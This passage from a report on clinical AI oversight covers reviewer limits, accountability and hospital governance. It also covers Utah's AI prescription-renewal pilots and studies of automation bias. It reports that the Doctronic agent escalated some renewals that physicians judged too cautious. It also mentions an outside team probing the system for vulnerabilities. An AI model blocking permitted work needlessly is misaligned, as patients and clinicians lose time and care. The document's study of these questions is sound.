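A ward could meet the four conditions in general and still expect one doctor to do a check that she can't do. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch "oversight asymmetry". It arises when an organisation expects a particular person to verify and correct an AI output, but that person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it effectively.

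The idea of asymmetry applies the four conditions to one reviewer and one task. The ward doctor can check a dose against the drug chart in seconds, but she can't tell from any chart whether the man's daughter has learned to help him out of bed safely if the nurse who taught her never wrote it down. Asymmetry exists only when a lack of time, knowledge or authority hinders the reviewer from finding a problem, correcting it, escalating it or signing with good reason. An AI error or a complaint about workload isn't enough by itself.

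Atiku and colleagues developed the concept from public discussions on Reddit. They searched 16 communities for conversations about AI in the discharge of newborns and found almost none. They then widened the question and compared discussions of discharge with separate discussions of AI in documentation and communication. They drew their themes from 49 threads containing 2,473 comments and replies. Of these threads, 41 were about discharge and only seven were about AI in documentation or communication.

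A poster in the discharge threads described a dispute much like the ward doctor's, over a newborn's discharge that nurses and physicians considered unsafe. Every nurse declined to sign, the nurse manager completed the paperwork, and the discharge went ahead. By contrast, a paediatric nurse practitioner who was sometimes the only clinician to see a child that day could rely on a senior doctor to review the case before any discharge. The nurse practitioner didn't have the final say either, but could reliably reach someone who did.

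In one of the AI threads, a rehabilitation clinician had received a well-written AI discharge summary that listed a patient's new medicines without explaining why anyone had started them. A reviewer can't find that reasoning by reading the summary more carefully, and has to go back to the notes or find the people who made the decision. Others found checking manageable. One clinician always read the AI's summaries of patient records, checked the consultation details and added what was missing, and still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time spent.

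Atiku and colleagues also distinguish authority over one output from authority over the system. The ward doctor may be allowed to delete the tablet from this man's plan but have no way to get the agent's medicine list corrected, so she will have to keep correcting similar errors.

The study gives hospitals reason to look for oversight asymmetry, but it can't show how common it is. Nobody in the study observed an AI system at a newborn's discharge. The researchers couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and people with unusual or contentious experiences may have been more likely to post. The theme about checking AI drafts is based on four threads.

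### Doing a task, deciding and being accountable

The scoping review of AI agents in nursing by El Arab and colleagues distinguishes three things that people tend to treat as one when a clinician signs: carrying out a task, having the authority to decide, and being accountable afterwards. In the discharge case, the agent writes the plan. Whoever can approve, change or stop it has the authority to decide. Whoever is accountable must explain what went wrong, investigate it, tell the man and his family, and arrange a remedy. The doctor's signature shows that she completed the approval step, but it doesn't show that she could have stopped the plan, or whether she, the hospital or the developer is accountable for the tablet.

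El Arab and colleagues found 28 reports by searching five databases and following citations up to September 2026. The reports cover clinical work, education, patient information and robotics. Only four evaluated live or prospectively assessed workflows with patients, and in all four, nurses or doctors kept authority over clinical decisions. In one, an AI voice system made 1,606 calls to prepare patients for procedures, and a registered nurse had to review and attest every encounter. In several of the other reports, experts only scored the AI's answers afterwards, which tests the system's quality but doesn't give anyone control over how it is used.

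None of the 28 reports compared ways of assigning accountability or evaluated what happened after an AI error, such as an investigation or redress. El Arab and colleagues raise the concern that nurses may have to answer for outputs they can't control, but they don't claim the studies demonstrated this. Hospitals may also have had accountability arrangements that the reports left out. The review has weaknesses too. It included only English-language reports, some of which shared a system or research team, and its reviewers did not formally assess each study's risk of bias.

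*Beyond Automation*, which proposes a framework for medical responsibility, argues that regulators shouldn't allocate responsibility simply by placing a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway. It says they should consider whether the person had the competence and conditions needed to oversee the pathway.

### What hospitals and developers would do, from purchase to withdrawal

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build the four conditions into every stage of a system's life, from procurement to decommissioning. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a way to divide this work. Developers would define what the system is for, document its limits and validate updates. Hospitals would choose it, test it locally, train staff, monitor it and respond to incidents. Clinicians would interpret its output for each patient.

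A hospital has the most leverage before it buys an AI system. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) recommends negotiating a contract that requires the developer to give notice of important changes and provide version histories, audit logs and evidence of performance in different patient groups. The contract should also let the hospital pause or disable the system, return to an earlier version where feasible, and end the agreement. If the hospital can't get essential terms, it should restrict its use of the system or decline it. Smaller organisations could share contract templates and procurement expertise.

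*From model failure to system harm* recommends testing before launch how staff respond when the AI gives wrong advice and when it withholds a recommendation. On the ward, this would mean putting a few stopped medicines in test plans and seeing whether the doctors catch them. Liu and Liu want the hospital to specify who reviews the output, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it. Atiku and colleagues add that the hospital should measure how long reviewing and correcting the output takes before it counts any time saved on drafting as time for more patients.

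Once the system is running, staff need somewhere to report repeated faults. Atiku and colleagues propose a named recipient with a duty to respond, and a process for changing workflow, staffing or the system's use in response to such reports. Liu and Liu would make approval conditional and subject to regular review. A group outside the team that runs the system, such as a safety office or a patient body, should also be able to force a review.

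*From model failure to system harm* calls for hospitals to decide in advance which problems will make them limit an agent's use or return to the previous arrangement. For example, after a set number of medicines had been restarted by mistake, a ward could switch off the agent's medicine list and have pharmacists write it until the developer fixed the fault. This works only if staff can still do the job safely without the agent, an ability that *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* counts as part of meaningful oversight.

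Most of these ideas are still proposals. Liu and Liu acknowledge that theirs lack empirical validation and could delay useful systems or favour large organisations. Published suggestions also tend to focus on helping the individual reviewer. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 24 of 140 papers proposed making the AI's reasoning accessible to clinicians and 14 proposed better training. Only six proposed governance frameworks with defined roles and escalation routes, and six proposed continued monitoring.

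### Whether imperfect review is still worth having

Supporters of clinician approval can reply that an unreliable check can still be useful. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 discharge plans, 50 of them with a dangerous error, and hurried doctors catch 40% of those errors. Their review would make 20 patients safer.

That reasoning holds if adding a reviewer changes nothing else, but, on the BMJ argument, a developer or hospital that counts on the doctor may do less safety work itself. As an invented example, suppose skipping a round of tests raised the number of dangerous plans from 50 to 100. Doctors who caught 40% of them would leave 60, more than the 50 the tested agent would have produced with no review. To settle the question, the two sides would need to measure how many errors reviewers stop and how much other safety work their presence displaces.

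Some evidence suggests that imperfect safeguards give people a chance to stop errors. El Arab and colleagues describe a randomised trial of AI-assisted outpatient reception in which the system flagged 34 of 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers for immediate review by a nurse. The false diabetes diagnosis in London was discovered because a nurse questioned the entry at a routine blood test. One participant interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that letting AI write patient histories straight into permanent records without human oversight would eventually cause "terrible mistakes".

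Most of the critics accept that human review should continue. Van de Sande and colleagues want to make it effective, Liu and Liu call existing oversight necessary, and Atiku and colleagues describe cases in which review worked. El Arab and colleagues would allow studies of reduced checking only after preliminary evidence and a governance review had shown that the studies were ethically acceptable. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price would for now give clinicians in the loop clear and limited roles, though his longer-term proposal is different. Toro-Tobon and colleagues reject the clinician as a failsafe, but this does not rule out review as one safeguard among several.

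Abulibdeh and colleagues are the least willing to assume that review helps everywhere. They argue that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have so many patients that oversight that requires a human to be constantly available is unrealistic and may even add risk. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, still treats human override as a non-negotiable requirement that buyers should verify at procurement. The two positions are fairly close, because the paper calls for a way for a patient or clinician to request human review before anyone acts on the output. A clinic with one doctor might manage that for contested cases, even if the doctor could never review every case.

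## Why some argue that agents should earn the right to act under audit

If a clinic's doctors can't review every case, the clinic could measure how often an agent makes mistakes, let it act alone on the tasks it does well, and check a sample of its work afterwards. This approach depends heavily on testing, because no doctor would catch an agent's error before it affected the patient, and on auditors noticing when a good agent gets worse. Utah has begun to try it with real prescriptions.

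### Testing AI as if nobody will correct it

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price would give clinicians clear and limited roles for now, but he doesn't want medical AI to depend on them in the long run. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument, most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI. Medical schools can teach them more, but Price expects automation bias to persist under pressure. The FDA still relies on clinicians' judgement, and so do small hospitals that can't afford to test software themselves.

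Some faults are also hard to detect from a single case. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray and one result would be unlikely to notice this, but a trial at a second hospital would quickly reveal it.

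Price therefore wants the FDA and medical organisations to evaluate AI systems as independent tools, with minimal help from clinicians during the test. Once a product is on the market, experts would audit random samples of its work. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 2% of cases. A developer who assumes that doctors will catch four out of five such errors might estimate the risk to patients at 0.4%. Under Price's approach, the developer would be judged on the full 2% and would have to lower it by improving the agent. This would partly address Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint that doctors end up guaranteeing other people's software. An agent that passed the evaluation could also work in a village clinic with no doctor.

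### The American Medical Association's four questions

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, adopted some of this reasoning on 13 October 2026. Its framework for agents that perform clinical functions holds that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Aarathi Kallur and a co-author, who summarised the framework for the National Law Review, list four questions for a clinic to answer:

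1. What clinical function does the AI perform? The clinic names the task, the patients and the setting. "Renewing lisinopril for adults whose dose hasn't changed in a year" would be a usable answer, and "handling refill requests" would be too broad.
2. What shows that the AI can do this, and what happens if it fails? The clinic looks at performance, safety, benefit, uncertainty and how well the evidence fits its own patients. It looks harder where a failure would do more harm.
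3. What may the AI do, and under what conditions? The clinic sets the limits of the agent's authority and the human or institutional oversight it needs.
4. Who is responsible for the risks and outcomes? The answer follows each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The AMA wants clinics to revisit the second and third answers often, so an agent can lose authority as well as gain it. The framework is not binding, and each clinic still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

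The word "institutional" appears to leave room for an audit in place of a doctor's signature, which is a notable concession from the AMA. In June its delegates had voted to keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Its chief executive, John Whyte, still doubts that any current system has earned the authority to act without a doctor's signature.

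### How Doctronic would move from approval to audit

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend parts of state law so that companies can test AI services. Doctronic, a telehealth company, has renewed prescriptions with AI under this arrangement since around the turn of the year. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene, although state and federal law would technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions.

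The woman who takes lisinopril could use the service, because the drug is one of roughly 190 on its list. She would verify her identity and photograph her pill bottle. The agent would compare the label with her history in Surescripts, a US network of prescription records, then ask about the drug's effects, any new illnesses and her other medicines. If she mentioned the ibuprofen, her case should go to a Utah-licensed physician. Otherwise, the agent could prepare a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as AI-generated so the pharmacist can question it. The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

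The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for physician review of the agent's prescription renewals. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the agent has acted. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

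The signed agreement sets the first stage at 250 patients in total, with no quota for any class of medication. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on a Politico story, instead describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so a quota for each would have required at least 2,250 reviews. Under the actual terms, the agent could complete the first stage having renewed very few blood thinners, then start renewing them without prior approval.

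The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score it must reach. Utah was stricter with a later company, Legion, which renews psychiatric medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

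### What Doctronic's first five months showed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the results that the state published in May from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the remaining 31% too cautious.

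Out of 100 requests, then, the AI recommended 72 renewals, and the first physician would have held back six or seven of them. It escalated the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. Unnecessary escalations take up physicians' time and make patients wait, but the six or seven renewals the physician would have held back matter more for safety, because in the later stages they would go straight to the pharmacy.

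Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Even 97% would fall short of Legion's first threshold, if the two pilots count agreement in the same way.

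The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors. But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had not asked about over-the-counter painkillers, both physicians could still have agreed with it and approved the lisinopril.

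Doctronic's earlier evidence came from a different task. The company told the state that its treatment plans had matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Those cases involved new complaints, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the system can judge whether a drug someone has taken for years is still suitable.

Other safety reports were mostly reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

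Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, and the state had begun an independent review. A physician was checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the results so far can only help predict how the agent would perform without that check.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no serious errors. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of 250 clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. A clean record therefore rules out rates above 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of cases quickly gives roughly the same limit.

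| Cases reviewed, none with a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

The true rate could be far lower than these limits. Whether a rate as high as the limit would be tolerable depends on the drug, since 120 serious errors with a blood thinner could include fatal bleeds.

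For Doctronic, 250 patients may also provide fewer than 250 useful tests, because the AI can make the dangerous mistake of renewing a drug the patient shouldn't take only when it recommends renewal. If each patient made one request and the AI recommended renewal for 72% of them, the first stage would test 180 recommendations. Finding no dangerous mistakes among them would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.7%. Patients who renew several drugs would add cases, but these wouldn't be fully separate tests, because one misunderstanding about a patient's health could affect all of that patient's renewals.

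The calculation also holds only if reviewers recognise serious errors, later patients resemble the first ones, and the agent stays the same. The agent may not stay the same for long. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals after seeing how many escalations were too cautious. That might well help patients, but the earlier version's cases without serious errors would be weaker evidence that the less cautious version is safe. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first.

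Monthly samples can reveal such a change, but they protect few of the patients it affects. For example, an agent might issue 2,000 renewals a month, of which auditors read 100 (5%). At a serious error rate of 0.3%, six patients a month would receive a bad renewal, and the auditors would have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. If an update raised the error rate to 2%, that chance would rise to 87% in the first month, but by the end of that month about 40 patients would have received a bad renewal. A clinic that relies on sampling therefore also needs a quick way to trace and contact everyone a faulty version has served.

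Auditors could use their time better by adding targeted checks to the random ones, such as reading every renewal of a blood thinner. They would still need the random sample to find problems nobody thought to look for.

### The doctors' objections and Utah's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

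The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They promised that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to the second stage, and said the state could change or cancel the pilot. They also invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, and the state and the board later set up a joint working group.

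The reply answers the worry about patients in the first stage. It does less to justify the later stages, because it relies mainly on the physician's approval, which those stages would remove.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, addressed that point in June, arguing that agreement between the AI and physician reviewers doesn't by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently. It said evaluators should also check whether the tool misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. The College opposes autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable, and it wants appropriate physician oversight even then. This sets a demanding standard for an agent to earn authority, and the College's call for physicians to review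 renewals at the time of renewal suggests that few agents would ever meet it.

Critics also objected that Doctronic's agent sees too little of the patient's history. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that a full health record can contain kidney tests, blood pressure trends and hospital notes that a prescription history lacks. A drug that a hospital doctor has stopped may still look active in the dispensing data, as might have happened with the 81-year-old man's blood pressure tablet in the discharge example.

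The office defended the pilot by comparing it with ordinary care. Covering clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. This is a fair test of the agent, since requiring it to be perfect would ignore the errors and delays in the present system. But the memorandum concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and past records matter most in long-term illness.

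The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, but not require either. It reasoned that a requirement would exclude many of the people the service might help most, such as the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and screening patients for signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner.

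The office argued for leniency partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it asks for laboratory results on file for blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that stayed on the list. For those drugs, at least, access to the record seems less optional than the office's general recommendation implies.

### Nolla and the next pilots

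Utah's next prescribing pilot gives an agent more authority over a less dangerous treatment. Nolla Health's app, which opened to patients on 5 October 2026, issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, then the software scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot excludes severe acne, oral drugs and pregnant patients.

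A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. Then a physician checks at least 10% each month. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes this last check as weekly, not monthly.

Even if Nolla's system made no serious errors in its first 100 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, so the pilot drops prior approval on weaker statistical evidence than Doctronic's would. That is easier to defend when the likely harm is a rash, and this reasoning fits the AMA's second question, which ties how strict the review is to the consequences of failure. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in tests before the pilot,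 but those were Nolla's internal tests.

The state appears to have learned from the Doctronic dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews. The company must report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also provides for state-vetted outside auditors to receive de-identified patient data.

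Two more companies joined at the same time. August AI plans to renew long-term medicines, and Expect Fitness drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Before either company reduces human oversight, regulators must decide that the evidence is good enough and give written approval. The state's slides for the licensing board mention about 40 further proposals, which officials asked the board to help evaluate. Reviewing that many pilots properly would take a lot of expert time. If regulators are overstretched, their audits could become a formality, just as an overstretched doctor's signature can.

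### Whether a doctor's check could make care worse

Utah assumes that physician review is the safe option and relaxes it in stages once the agent has proved reliable. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in JAMA in August 2026, challenges that assumption. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, with or without AI, on five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease.

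Emanuel and his co-authors expect humans in or on the loop to worsen the AI's performance. They argue that if AI is consistently more accurate than doctors, a doctor who overrules it will replace right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse, unless the doctor can tell which answers are wrong. The g-AMIE study is a small example, since physicians' edits to the agent's list of diagnoses made the list worse more often than better. How AI alone compares with physicians across many studies is a separate question, and the answer may differ by task.

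They predict that superior autonomous AI will be ready for some real medical workflows by 2030. Advisory Board (2026) identifies two of the co-authors as the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, chief executive of Curai Health. Both may have a commercial interest in that future, which is a good reason to want independent tests but doesn't make the argument wrong. As epocrates points out, there is also no way yet to pay for care without a clinician, and liability rules assume human supervision.

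The AMA's Whyte rejected the conclusion. He told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine, and that patients with chest pain wouldn't want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. This doesn't rebut the claim about the five tasks, because AI could be better at all of them and still be unable to run an emergency department. Whyte's stronger point is that care includes more than the task at hand. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello gives the example of doctors using an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Some patients could miss that visit even if an agent renewed every drug correctly.

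If Emanuel and his co-authors are right, Utah is also using a poor measure of success. An agent that was better than its reviewers would disagree with them whenever they were wrong, so a rule requiring 98% agreement could hold it back for making correct decisions. If they are wrong, high agreement could still hide errors that the agent and its reviewers share. In both cases, auditors would have to track patients' outcomes after the renewal, including hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses. Utah has scheduled most of its outcome measures for the later stages, when fewer physicians would be checking.

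## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

High agreement between an agent and its reviewers is reassuring only if the reviewers would have noticed the agent's mistakes. Researchers usually test this by giving clinicians incorrect advice and counting how often the clinicians follow it. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* concludes that clinicians' decisions get substantially worse when the AI is wrong, and that individual clinicians often can't reliably tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. The number of errors they miss varies greatly with their experience and the kind of error.

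### Physicians trained to question ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the Lahore trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which version a participant had received, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

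| Result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice the gap in the table. The second group would have scored around 23 points lower on those cases and put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

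The trial had no group that worked without AI, so its results can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than their own judgement would have. Part of the gap may come from good advice that the second group didn't get. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that there was no untrained group either. The course didn't prevent the effect, but physicians who hadn't taken it might have done even worse. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, later tested whether small prompts could help.

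### Radiologists who follow a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, had already found the same weakness in specialists reading images. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would come to trust it, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

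| Radiologist's experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have missed that wrong suggestions misled its junior readers more often. Experience helped considerably when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those mammograms right.

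In a smaller simulation, wrong AI estimates reduced the accuracy of junior radiology residents much more than that of senior ones. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents in Turkey 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half the estimates were wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the lesion was cancerous, their accuracy fell from 92% with a right estimate to 48% with a wrong one. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

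These trainees resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The residents read a written description of each finding, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so the wrong advice visibly contradicted the text. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, which left more room for doubt.

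The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The junior group's median rating was 4 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones, while the senior group's was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones. So the junior residents were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates, but often not enough to change their decision.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnoses worsened by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, replacing the agent with a confident colleague wouldn't remove the problem.

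Clinicians can also miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors. This kind of error still matters for agents, because a draft can leave something out even when everything it states is true.

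### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

A doctor who works with the same agent for months can also notice that it is wrong when some patients' results contradict it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians in total, that tested whether physicians learn from such results.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

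The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated how well it worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. The physicians overestimated the drug's effect in the "highly sensitive" group, rating it 69.5 on average, compared with 51 for the other patients.

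The physicians followed the labels, which produced results that seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more of the "highly sensitive" group received the drug. A physician had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label to recognize this, but the average participant left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much from.

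In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians gave 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway, so the AI's label doesn't explain the whole error, but it did make the error larger.

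Vinas and colleagues expected physicians to follow the system more closely if they liked AI or thought the system was reliable. They asked about these attitudes only in the first experiment, where neither made a significant difference. The scoping review, by contrast, found that trust in AI consistently predicted whether clinicians accepted its recommendations. A hospital would be unwise to assume that its sceptical doctors will catch the AI's errors.

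The physicians in these experiments knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and might reasonably have assumed that somebody had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it could be sensible under those conditions, but argue that the recoveries should still have changed the physicians' ratings. They recruited participants online and relied on them to report their own profession. No group saw labels from a human source, so the physicians may have been responding more to the labels themselves than to the fact that they came from an AI.

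Clinicians in real hospitals have used a poor system without recognising how poor it was. The Epic Sepsis Model warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later check against 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor had seen the alerts one patient at a time, and real outcomes take longer to appear and are harder to interpret than those in the experiment.

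### Real errors in children's discharge summaries

A trial in a children's emergency department comes closest to measuring how well clinicians detect AI errors in ordinary work, because the doctors reviewed the model's own mistakes in documents for real patients. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial paper, which appeared as a preprint in October. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive a discharge document that staff assembled from a template or one that a language model drafted and a doctor reviewed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

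The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but still missed many of the model's errors. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support (82%), but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). With so few errors of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be from about 60% to 95% for the unsupported statements and from 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. Still, chance alone would not easily explain the difference.

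An invented symptom may stand out to a doctor who has just examined the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably harder to notice, because it replaces something that was in the notes with a plausible medical term. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either would look natural in a list of past illnesses.

Twenty of the 44 errors therefore got past the doctors, about one for every three AI-assisted documents. The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be seriously consequential, but 58 documents are too few to rule out a serious error in as many as 5% of cases. Families understood their instructions about equally well in both groups. The trial took place at a single hospital and didn't follow the children's health in the long term.

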